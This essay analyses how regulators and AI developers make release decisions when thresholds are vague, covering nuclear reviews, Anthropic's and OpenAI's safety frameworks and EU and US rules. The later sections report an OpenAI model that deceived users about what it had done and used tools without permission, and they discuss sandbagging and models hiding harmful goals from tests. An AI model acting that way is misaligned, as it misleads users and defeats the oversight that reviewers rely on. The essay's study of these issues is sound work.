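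The regulators were formally independent of the companies in all three cases, but the FAA depended on analysis that Boeing supplied and did not notice what was missing. NRC staff had a subtler conflict, since they were checking whether their own earlier approval had been justified. Someone in that position may be slow to conclude that the original criterion was bad. The advisory committee could have provided a fresh opinion, which is a good reason to have let it assess more than one closure. ONR's assessors also returned to their own earlier work, but they had recorded their doubts openly in 2011, so closing an issue didn't require them to admit a mistake.

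### Does a later decision make refusal harder?

The best argument for conditional approval is that some details go out of date if a regulator fixes them too early. A utility may order its control system a decade after the vendor designed the reactor. If the NRC had fixed the choice of computer in 1992, the operator might have had to search for obsolete parts or apply for permission to replace them. A full set of rules for lithium-ion batteries in 2004 would have had the same problem, because large ones had seen little use on aircraft. Taylor also expected that vendors would not use the freedom to make every plant different, since copying the first would be cheaper.

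This argument covers less than its supporters claimed. Computer parts change quickly, but the need to keep shutdown channels separate and to test a battery with its ground wire attached stays the same. A regulator can usually set what a system must achieve, and how to check it, well before anyone picks the components.

On the other side, refusal becomes more expensive as construction goes on. People usually call this the sunk cost problem, but even a rational decision-maker with no attachment to money already spent would become more lenient when weighing costs against risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant costs \$10 billion to build, will be worth \$12 billion when finished, and would cause \$100 billion of damage if it has a certain fault that can't be repaired.

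Before construction, approval gains \$2 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the fault is below 2%. Once the plant is built, the \$10 billion has been spent whether or not the plant is approved. Approval now gains the full \$12 billion, so it is worthwhile up to a 12% chance. The acceptable risk is six times higher, even though the danger is the same and nobody has reasoned incorrectly.

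A regulator may be legally required to ignore the owner's investment, and repairing a plant usually costs less than scrapping it. Both reduce the investment's influence on the review, but it could still affect how generously a reviewer interprets a vague criterion, particularly if the utility has customers waiting for electricity. The regulator can guard against this by setting a limit before construction, because a later reviewer would have to relax it openly.

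The British hold point avoids much of the problem because it comes before construction. ONR could have refused final acceptance while most of the money for a plant was still unspent, and Westinghouse could stop for more than two years without leaving a reactor half built. But the hold point can delay construction, so a company that needs to start building by a certain date may see little value in an interim acceptance.

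Refusal was also harder for the NRC because Part 52 was supposed to spare utilities a late argument about the design. Taylor warned that even a criterion the staff had accepted early in construction could be raised at a public hearing just before operation. A bank lending to the utility would want to remove that chance, which opponents of the plant would welcome. But the more a regulator assures the bank that the last check is a formality, the less useful that check is if the missing part of the design turns out to be unsafe.

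## How have AI developers decided on releases when their thresholds could not be measured?

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly used judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold they could not measure. When they already knew which safeguards a dangerous model would need, they often added them without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Adding safeguards early works much less well at the higher thresholds, where nobody has fully defined the safeguards either.

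In the decisions below, each company reviewed its own product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams test the model and write a report, a separate internal team criticises the report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

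### A promise to define the next level

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. The company didn't yet know what ASL-4 should contain. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it therefore promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This deadline was sensible because it was tied to an event rather than a date.

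Anthropic's deadline for defining ASL-4 arrived in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, its first model to trigger ASL-3 protections. The newsletter Obsolete objected that the latest version of the policy still didn't publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy lacked.

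Obsolete had the better argument. Anthropic had, as it claimed, said which abilities would trigger ASL-4, but a threshold with neither a test nor a list of safeguards is only part of a definition. In February 2026, Anthropic itself described ASL-4 and the levels above it as "largely undefined". It said it had left them that way on purpose and had hoped to fill them in later. That hope is weaker than the commitment it made in 2023.

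The change was also easy to miss. Anthropic discussed it in a marked-up copy of the policy but didn't mention it explicitly in the main list of revisions on its website. A numbered list of open issues like the British nuclear regulator's would have made a lapsed promise much more visible.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the 2023 policy, it reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish a required safety margin, the "6x scaling buffer". Unlike a spacecraft team tracking mass, Anthropic had no unit for dangerous ability. Its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

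### Precaution, and where it stops working

Anthropic applied a precautionary rule and activated ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, although it had not proved that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said only that the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible".

This was fairly easy to do because Anthropic had already defined ASL-3 in detail and knew what to build. It later judged the cost reasonable. If the model turned out to be harmless, Anthropic would have spent money on unnecessary filters and blocked some innocent requests, but it could still sell the model.

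At a level with no known safeguards, a precautionary rule would stop the release. As an invented example, suppose that a dangerous model would cause \$10 billion of damage, that safeguards costing \$50 million would prevent all of it, and that the release is worth \$2 billion. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance of danger is above 0.5%. Without safeguards, withholding the model is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. A company weighing only these costs would therefore tolerate a chance of danger 40 times as high at the higher level, although the potential damage is the same.

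Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, was partly a response to this problem. Anthropic said it had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its other two reasons for the rewrite were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some of the safeguards it had planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

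Anthropic gave biology as its example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low or that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

The ambiguity also weakened Anthropic's case to outsiders. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. It could add its own safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had reached a threshold, but that uncertainty was a poor argument for asking a competitor to do the same.

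Under the earlier policy, reaching a threshold required Anthropic to have certain safeguards before it launched a model, or in some cases trained one. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Another new document, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months and assesses how dangerous Anthropic's models are with their safeguards in place. Outside experts must review it in some circumstances. The ASL-3 commitment for chemical and biological weapons remains.

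The obvious objection is that Anthropic weakened its conditions for release as its models approached them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic replied that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as it could under version 3.0. That is correct, but any company can choose to pause, and the old pledge mattered because it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue.

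Anthropic's best defence is that it could have kept the old structure and made ASL-4 easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. An openly weaker commitment is better than a requirement that any model would meet, because outsiders can see what has changed. But outsiders still can't stop a release by appealing to a goal that Anthropic grades for itself.

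### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but judged the model under the earlier thresholds. The hardest threshold to judge was AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

Anthropic had written automated tests to rule this out, reasoning that a model that fails at short research tasks can't do a researcher's whole job. It gives the following results for some of those tests and for one test of a lower threshold.

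| Task | Limit | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Make low-level code run faster | 100 times faster | 190 times at best with the standard setup, 427 with an experimental one |
| Improve a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | error of 5.3 | error of 5.86 at best |
| Solve 45 difficult programming problems (lower threshold) | more than 22.5 solved | 21.24 on average |

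Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 passed that speedup only with the experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The change of scaffold more than doubled the model's measured ability without any change to the model. A reviewer who saw only the standard result would have thought the model was much further from the threshold.

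The results on the programming problems suggested the opposite, so the tests evidently don't all measure the same thing. The model fell just short of the limit on these problems, even though they test for a lower level of ability, whose requirements Anthropic had already met.

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests for this threshold were saturated, so it based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools.

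Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. For example, some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 answered yes.

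The follow-up was reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the original count. But Anthropic describes following up only with people who had said yes, so the number of yeses could only go down. If one in five of the respondents who said no would also have changed their minds, following up with them would have added about two yeses. People may also find it hard to defend an inconvenient answer when their employer asks about it.

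Even at face value, a result of none out of 16 is weak evidence about the rest of the staff. If the 16 were a random sample, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the share who would say yes would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 17\%.$$

Anthropic didn't choose the participants at random. It deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles because earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users. This should give a better picture of ordinary work, but the company acknowledged that it also brings in people with less experience of what the model can do.

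The survey had no pass mark either. Anthropic said it would broadly expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its departments for a model that had crossed the threshold, and five out of 16 might count as many. If the company had decided beforehand that four yeses would be too many, the model would have failed on the first count, and the follow-up would have looked like an attempt to overturn that result.

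Staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, or twice as productive.

That figure exposed an ambiguity in version 3.0, which had a new threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. According to Anthropic, this could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. On the productivity reading, the median answer for Opus 4.6 was already at the threshold. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company meant the rate of capability improvement.

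Staff productivity and the rate of capability improvement can differ a lot. Suppose researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run. If they work twice as fast in the other half, the project takes 75% of the original time, so progress is only a third faster. Anthropic's choice therefore makes sense, but the rate of capability improvement is harder to measure than staff productivity, and the model's effect on that rate is even harder to measure.

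### Other thresholds for Opus 4.6

Biology presented similar problems. In one test, the model scored about 60% on unusual biology questions, while people with biology PhDs had scored 14% on a subset of them. Anthropic said it was unclear what score should count as a pass. It also worried about a "frog-boiling effect", where each model is only a little better than the last and nobody notices when one becomes dangerous.

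Anthropic ruled out the higher biological threshold for Opus 4.6 mainly because experts who worked with the model in a trial still made critical errors that would have ruined their protocols. In the trial, the model was slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The company said its conclusion was less clear than it would have liked, partly because it had limited access to information about who might build biological weapons and what help they would need.

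Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so no cyber test result could have triggered a new safety level. Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's current cyber tests, and Anthropic said it would build harder ones and watch more closely for misuse.

Under time pressure, the company also used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that tested it. The company thought the risk was low because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. But a model with such goals might have tried to hide them, so that evidence would be least reliable if the model did have them. Reviewers need some tools that the model they are reviewing didn't help to debug.

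### A safety argument that doesn't wait for the verdict

Much less depended on the survey's result because Anthropic did most of what the higher threshold, AI R&D-4, would have required. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written argument that the company had found and reduced the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had promised to write this argument for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

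Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* was the result. It concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 taking harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". The argument makes four main claims:

- Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
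- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
- It has limited ability to reason without leaving a readable record and to carry out long, complex plans.

The third and fourth claims depend on what the model can't do. One reason given for the fourth is the model's limited ability in long software tasks, which was also an important issue in the staff survey. Because of the report, Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether the model could replace a researcher, but the decision still depends on judgements about the model's ability.

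Some of the other evidence is also hard to test. Anthropic argued that its training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power, but it had no satisfactory definition of "narrow". It asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each task from 0 to 100 for this danger, and none scored above 18. The scores are useful for finding the worst tasks. They are less useful for showing that the tasks are safe, because they depend on the judgement of an earlier Anthropic model and nobody knows what score would be dangerous.

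Anthropic acknowledges in the report that the argument from experience with Opus 4.5 works only because the two models are similar, so a big jump in ability would weaken it. It published the report on 10 February, after the release, so outsiders could criticise the argument but not affect the original decision.

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could create "unprecedented new pathways" to it. A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

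Both general definitions rely heavily on the reviewer's judgment. The Critical level also starts the review earlier, which is valuable for cyber capabilities because a model can attack a computer network while its developer is still testing it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies its thresholds only to risks that meet five conditions, one of which is that they are measurable. Other risks go on a list for further research, which in 2025 included "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards. This keeps untestable criteria out of the framework, but it means a serious risk can have no threshold. Anthropic's policy also had no threshold for cyberattacks in February 2026, even though the company had many tests in that area.

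The Decoder reported that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model. From OpenAI's point of view, restraint may achieve little if the same danger already exists elsewhere. But with this provision, a reviewer can no longer tell from the model alone whether it should pass, and each company has a reason to describe its competitors' safeguards as weak.

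OpenAI was already using a precautionary rule by December 2025, when it said it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg). It applied similar reasoning to the Critical level on 7 August 2026, when, according to Reuters, it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra because the model might be Critical. The evidence was still preliminary, but the precautionary rule delayed a significant number of research jobs until they met a higher security standard.

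"Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard if a company takes it literally. Suppose a model fails all 50 independent attempts to break into a well-defended system. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the same calculation as for the survey. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. If the criterion is vague, no number of failures is enough, because someone can always suggest a different target or a better scaffold. In practice, the company has to decide which doubts are serious enough to act on.

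According to its *Path to Astra* (2026) and AFP, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and began a limited release two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Reaching the Critical level changed which safeguards OpenAI needed but did not block the release. The company judged those safeguards sufficient.

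By August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The old thresholds probably needed work, and OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards than before. But rewriting thresholds at that stage has the same weakness as choosing the cargo spacecraft's stopping distance after the test. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company chose a new limit because it matches the danger or because it allows the model to be released.

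### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, according to an article quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services when this might be unsafe.

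OpenAI compared the new model with its predecessor, which is much easier than deciding how much deception is acceptable in general. The release decision didn't depend on the High or Critical level, since a model could be far too weak to reach either and still lie to its users about whether it had finished their work.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor works only if the predecessor was good enough. It could also let standards slip gradually. If a company tolerates a rise of one percentage point in each release because the difference is too small to detect, ten releases could add ten points. Anthropic's worry about frog-boiling applies here too. One remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed older model as well as with the latest one.

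OpenAI also gave up unusually little by not releasing the model. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so the company still had a new product to sell. It also hoped to save most of the work by using the same base model for further training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as a normal business one because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI did stop the release on safety grounds, but it also had commercial reasons to do so. The case is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a more profitable model whose faults didn't annoy customers.

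### Reviews before training and between stages

A review just before release comes too late for a model that can do damage during training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve.

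Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat a safety case as an argument about deployment. Before a training run, the finished system doesn't exist yet, so developers have to argue about the people, rules and equipment around it, and about a model whose abilities they can only forecast. A nuclear regulator reviewing an incomplete reactor design is in a similar position, except that a reactor doesn't gain new abilities while it is being built.

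Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any one of them could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists a research head or vice-president, a head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews.

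When each reviewer can veto a release, the strictest one decides, which is good when the criteria are vague. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw and judge independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. A shared mistaken assumption would remove most of this benefit, and these reviewers would all be OpenAI managers reading the same document.

The rule can also stop acceptable runs. If each reviewer would wrongly veto 10% of them, 27% would stop. Managers who want to avoid this may start agreeing on a decision before the review, and the extra vetoes would then add little protection. Holding a research head accountable for accidents gives them a reason to be careful, but they also have a reason not to use the veto if their performance review depends on a successful model.

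By November, OpenAI had a sequence of gates somewhat like NASA's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to the public. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and access.

This lets the company answer a narrower question at each step and learn from its own employees' use before it sells the model. But the decision still depends on what counts as "sufficient". OpenAI added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. NASA's technical authority, by contrast, must agree to any plan for making up a shortfall in a review. A panel that may see a decision offers weaker protection than one that must approve it, particularly when the criteria give management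 so much discretion.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic also moved some safety decisions to an earlier stage. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first phase of training its next frontier model from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training, and that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. More than 100 additional employees would move to safety work.

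Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei wrote that the delays to internal and commercial launches had been costly. Anthropic accepted these costs soon after gaining new shareholders, having begun trading on the stock market earlier that month.

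A delay gives a company time to gather evidence, but waiting doesn't show that the evidence is good. If Anthropic hasn't met its new standards by January, it will have to postpone training again or interpret them generously. The 14-day wait has the same limitation. Anyone can check whether two weeks have passed, and a serious problem might well appear in that time, but two weeks without one is weak evidence that a model is safe to use for research.

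Amodei presented these measures as part of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices pressure others to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that the top Anthropic is aiming for is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company also encourages its competitors to build powerful AI faster. The objection is strongest where a criterion is vague, because competitors can adopt a review without matching its strictness, and customers would have trouble telling the difference.

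### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). They would also report incidents and help assess models and training methods. The work had begun by the time Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

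The first came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content.

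Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have a narrower task and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is well qualified, but it also wrote the unusual biology questions Anthropic used on Opus 4.6. If the chapter relies on similar questions, SecureBio will be judging evidence from tests it designed. The American nuclear regulator's staff had a similar conflict when they checked designs against criteria they had approved.

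Experts quoted by CNA doubt the independence of Anthropic's evaluators because Anthropic chooses them. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. METR's terms suggest that Anthropic gave up some of that control during the negotiations.

Under the arrangement that CNA describes, METR can inspect and publish but cannot stop a release, so its role is more like an auditor's. It can check whether Anthropic ran a test as described, but if the threshold has no limit, METR has to judge the result itself, just as the company does.

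Close access would still have helped with Opus 4.6, because an evaluator in the building could have spoken privately to the five people who changed their answers and to a few of the eleven who had said no. The evaluator would have learned whether the follow-up had pushed people towards one answer, though this might not have settled whether the model could replace a researcher.

### Would exact limits have helped?

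Most developers give reviewers less to work with than Anthropic and OpenAI do. Researchers graded 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks and gave them scores between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. The scores depend on the graders' list of good practices, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But the median is low enough that most of the frameworks could still be weak even if the graders were much too strict.

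xAI's framework sets a numerical threshold, which the other frameworks often lack. A model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test of dishonesty, so two reviewers with the same results would agree on whether it had passed.

The limit of half seems arbitrary. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, yet in ten independent situations like those in the test, its chance of being honest every time would be $0.51^{10}$, or about 1 in 840. Tests of dishonesty often include incentives to lie, so the model would probably lie less in ordinary use, but a single overall rate doesn't show how much less. The rate also gives a lie about a film review the same weight as a lie about whether a safety check has run.

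The limit rules out the very worst models and commits xAI to publicly checkable behaviour on one test, but it provides much less protection than its precision suggests.

OpenAI's comparison with a predecessor has different faults. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had lied on 5% of such a test and GPT-6.1 Astra on 10%. Both would have been well within xAI's limit, but the comparison would have shown the decline. If the older model had lied 70% of the time and the newer one 60%, the newer model would have passed the comparison but failed xAI's limit. A developer could use both rules with little extra work, but would still have to explain why any particular rate of lying is low enough.

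## What happens when governments set a gate before its criteria exist?

Governments that set a gate before its criteria exist tend either to postpone it or to let officials decide case by case. The European Union postponed its gate for high-risk AI systems by at least a year because the technical criteria were late. In the United States, officials began reviewing new models before they had finished the rules, and briefly approved one model's customers individually.

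### Europe waits for its standards

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI safety component in a lift. A company must establish that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". For the ranking software, accuracy could mean how often it agrees with human recruiters or how well the people hired later perform, and the Act sets no maximum error rate.

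Harmonised standards should supply these details. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a company that follows one gets a legal presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the matching requirement. The presumption starts only when the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks that the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. A company can also prove compliance without the standards, but then it has to defend its own reading of "appropriate".

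A timeline from the Council of the EU helps explain the delay. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the Act's final text was not published until July 2024. The drafting committee therefore spent its first year writing criteria for an unfinished law and had nine months left once the law was settled. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had no time to change their products.

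In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft standard that does well in public consultation can skip the formal vote, with the committee dealing with any comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They called this exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but companies may have to follow a standard with a fault that somebody has already pointed out.

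The speed also makes it more important to know who is writing the standards. If the two bodies' committee decides what "appropriate" accuracy means, it has more influence over the gate than most of the legislators who voted for it. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed questions about the bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on the committee, according to an Ombudsman document. The Ombudsman announced on 27 November that she wanted the Commission to act on transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

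### What the postponement changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts by a year, to 2 August 2028 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The duties themselves did not change, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* points out.

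Only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole procedure. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's provision on that subject. The maker of the ranking software could follow the standard fully and still not know how accurate the software has to be. The American nuclear regulator had a similar problem with reactor control rooms, where it could approve the design team's procedures but not the rooms themselves.

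The committee has published 18 documents and has 35 more in development, according to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so counting them all overstates progress towards testable criteria.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of public consultation to legal effect. At that pace, a standard on accuracy would have to enter consultation by the end of 2026 to take effect before December 2027. Companies would again receive the standard just as the duty began.

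Part of the argument for waiting is consistency. If the duties had applied in August 2026, each company would have chosen its own measure of accuracy, and authorities in 27 countries could have judged the same product differently. Some companies would have rebuilt their systems to meet requirements they had guessed, then rebuilt them again to meet the standard. The Omnibus also cites delays in setting up national authorities, so some countries might have had nobody to carry out the checks.

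But even a vague duty rules out clear failures. Software that ranks applicants no better than chance isn't appropriately accurate on any reading, and a company that never tested its product can't produce test results. Several other duties in the Act, such as keeping logs and writing technical documentation, depend much less on a numerical limit. Legislators could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed only the ones that needed a standard.

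The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that goes on sale before the new date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company could launch ranking software in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Companies therefore have an incentive to rush products out before the criteria arrive, and when they update the software, they can argue that the changes aren't "significant".

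The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If legislators had tied the start to the standards' publication, companies would have been sure of having criteria, but the drafting committee could have delayed the law by working slowly. With fixed dates, Europe risks facing the same choice again in late 2027.

### Washington reviews models one at a time

President Donald Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary review of new AI models. Developers would offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. Weeks later, OpenAI was still helping the administration develop the framework and a repeatable release process. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* reports that companies and the government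 were working without final rules, which OpenAI expected to follow under the order.

Amodei wanted more than a voluntary review. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that he had called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warned against overly broad powers.

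Two days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. It issued an export control order telling Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable is for the general public and has some safeguards that Mythos lacks. Anthropic disabled both for all users.

Anthropic had apparently sought the government's view first. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic had worked with officials to find security flaws in Fable, and that the officials didn't object when it announced the release. Anthropic could reasonably have taken their silence as a pass, but nobody had agreed that it would count as one.

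The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's bad relationship with the Pentagon was probably a factor in the suspension. The government had classified the company as a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused access for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Officials gave national security as the reason, and they may have had good evidence. But "national security" has no measure or limit, so outsiders can't check whether Fable was suspended because it failed a test or because Anthropic was out of favour.

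Then, in late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later warned OpenAI not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, so the company was unsure who its reviewers were as well as what they wanted.

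Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he objected to the government choosing OpenAI's customers. The company accepted the arrangement as a temporary step and asked that it not become permanent.

| Decision in 2026 | What officials or companies gave as the criterion |
|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Up to 30 days of early access to "covered frontier models" |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | National security |
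| Partial return of Mythos 5, late June | The user is a "trusted" US organisation |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, late June | The government approves each customer |
| Return of Fable 5, around the start of July | Officials lift the restrictions |
| General release of GPT-5.6, early July | Government testing is complete |

Nothing in the right-hand column would let two reviewers with the same test results reach the same verdict. The last row comes closest, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI also sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

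The reviews were quick. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic less than three weeks after imposing them, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, and GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks after its limited release. Officials with no written criteria can respond to a new danger within days, while Europe has needed more than three years to produce one harmonised standard. But without criteria, a company can't prepare for the review or show that the verdict was wrong.

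A written criterion would also have to allow for some failure. Anthropic has warned that full protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) is "probably impossible". An official who lets a model like Fable return therefore accepts some chance of a jailbreak. Without a stated limit on that chance, the next official may accept a much larger or smaller one.

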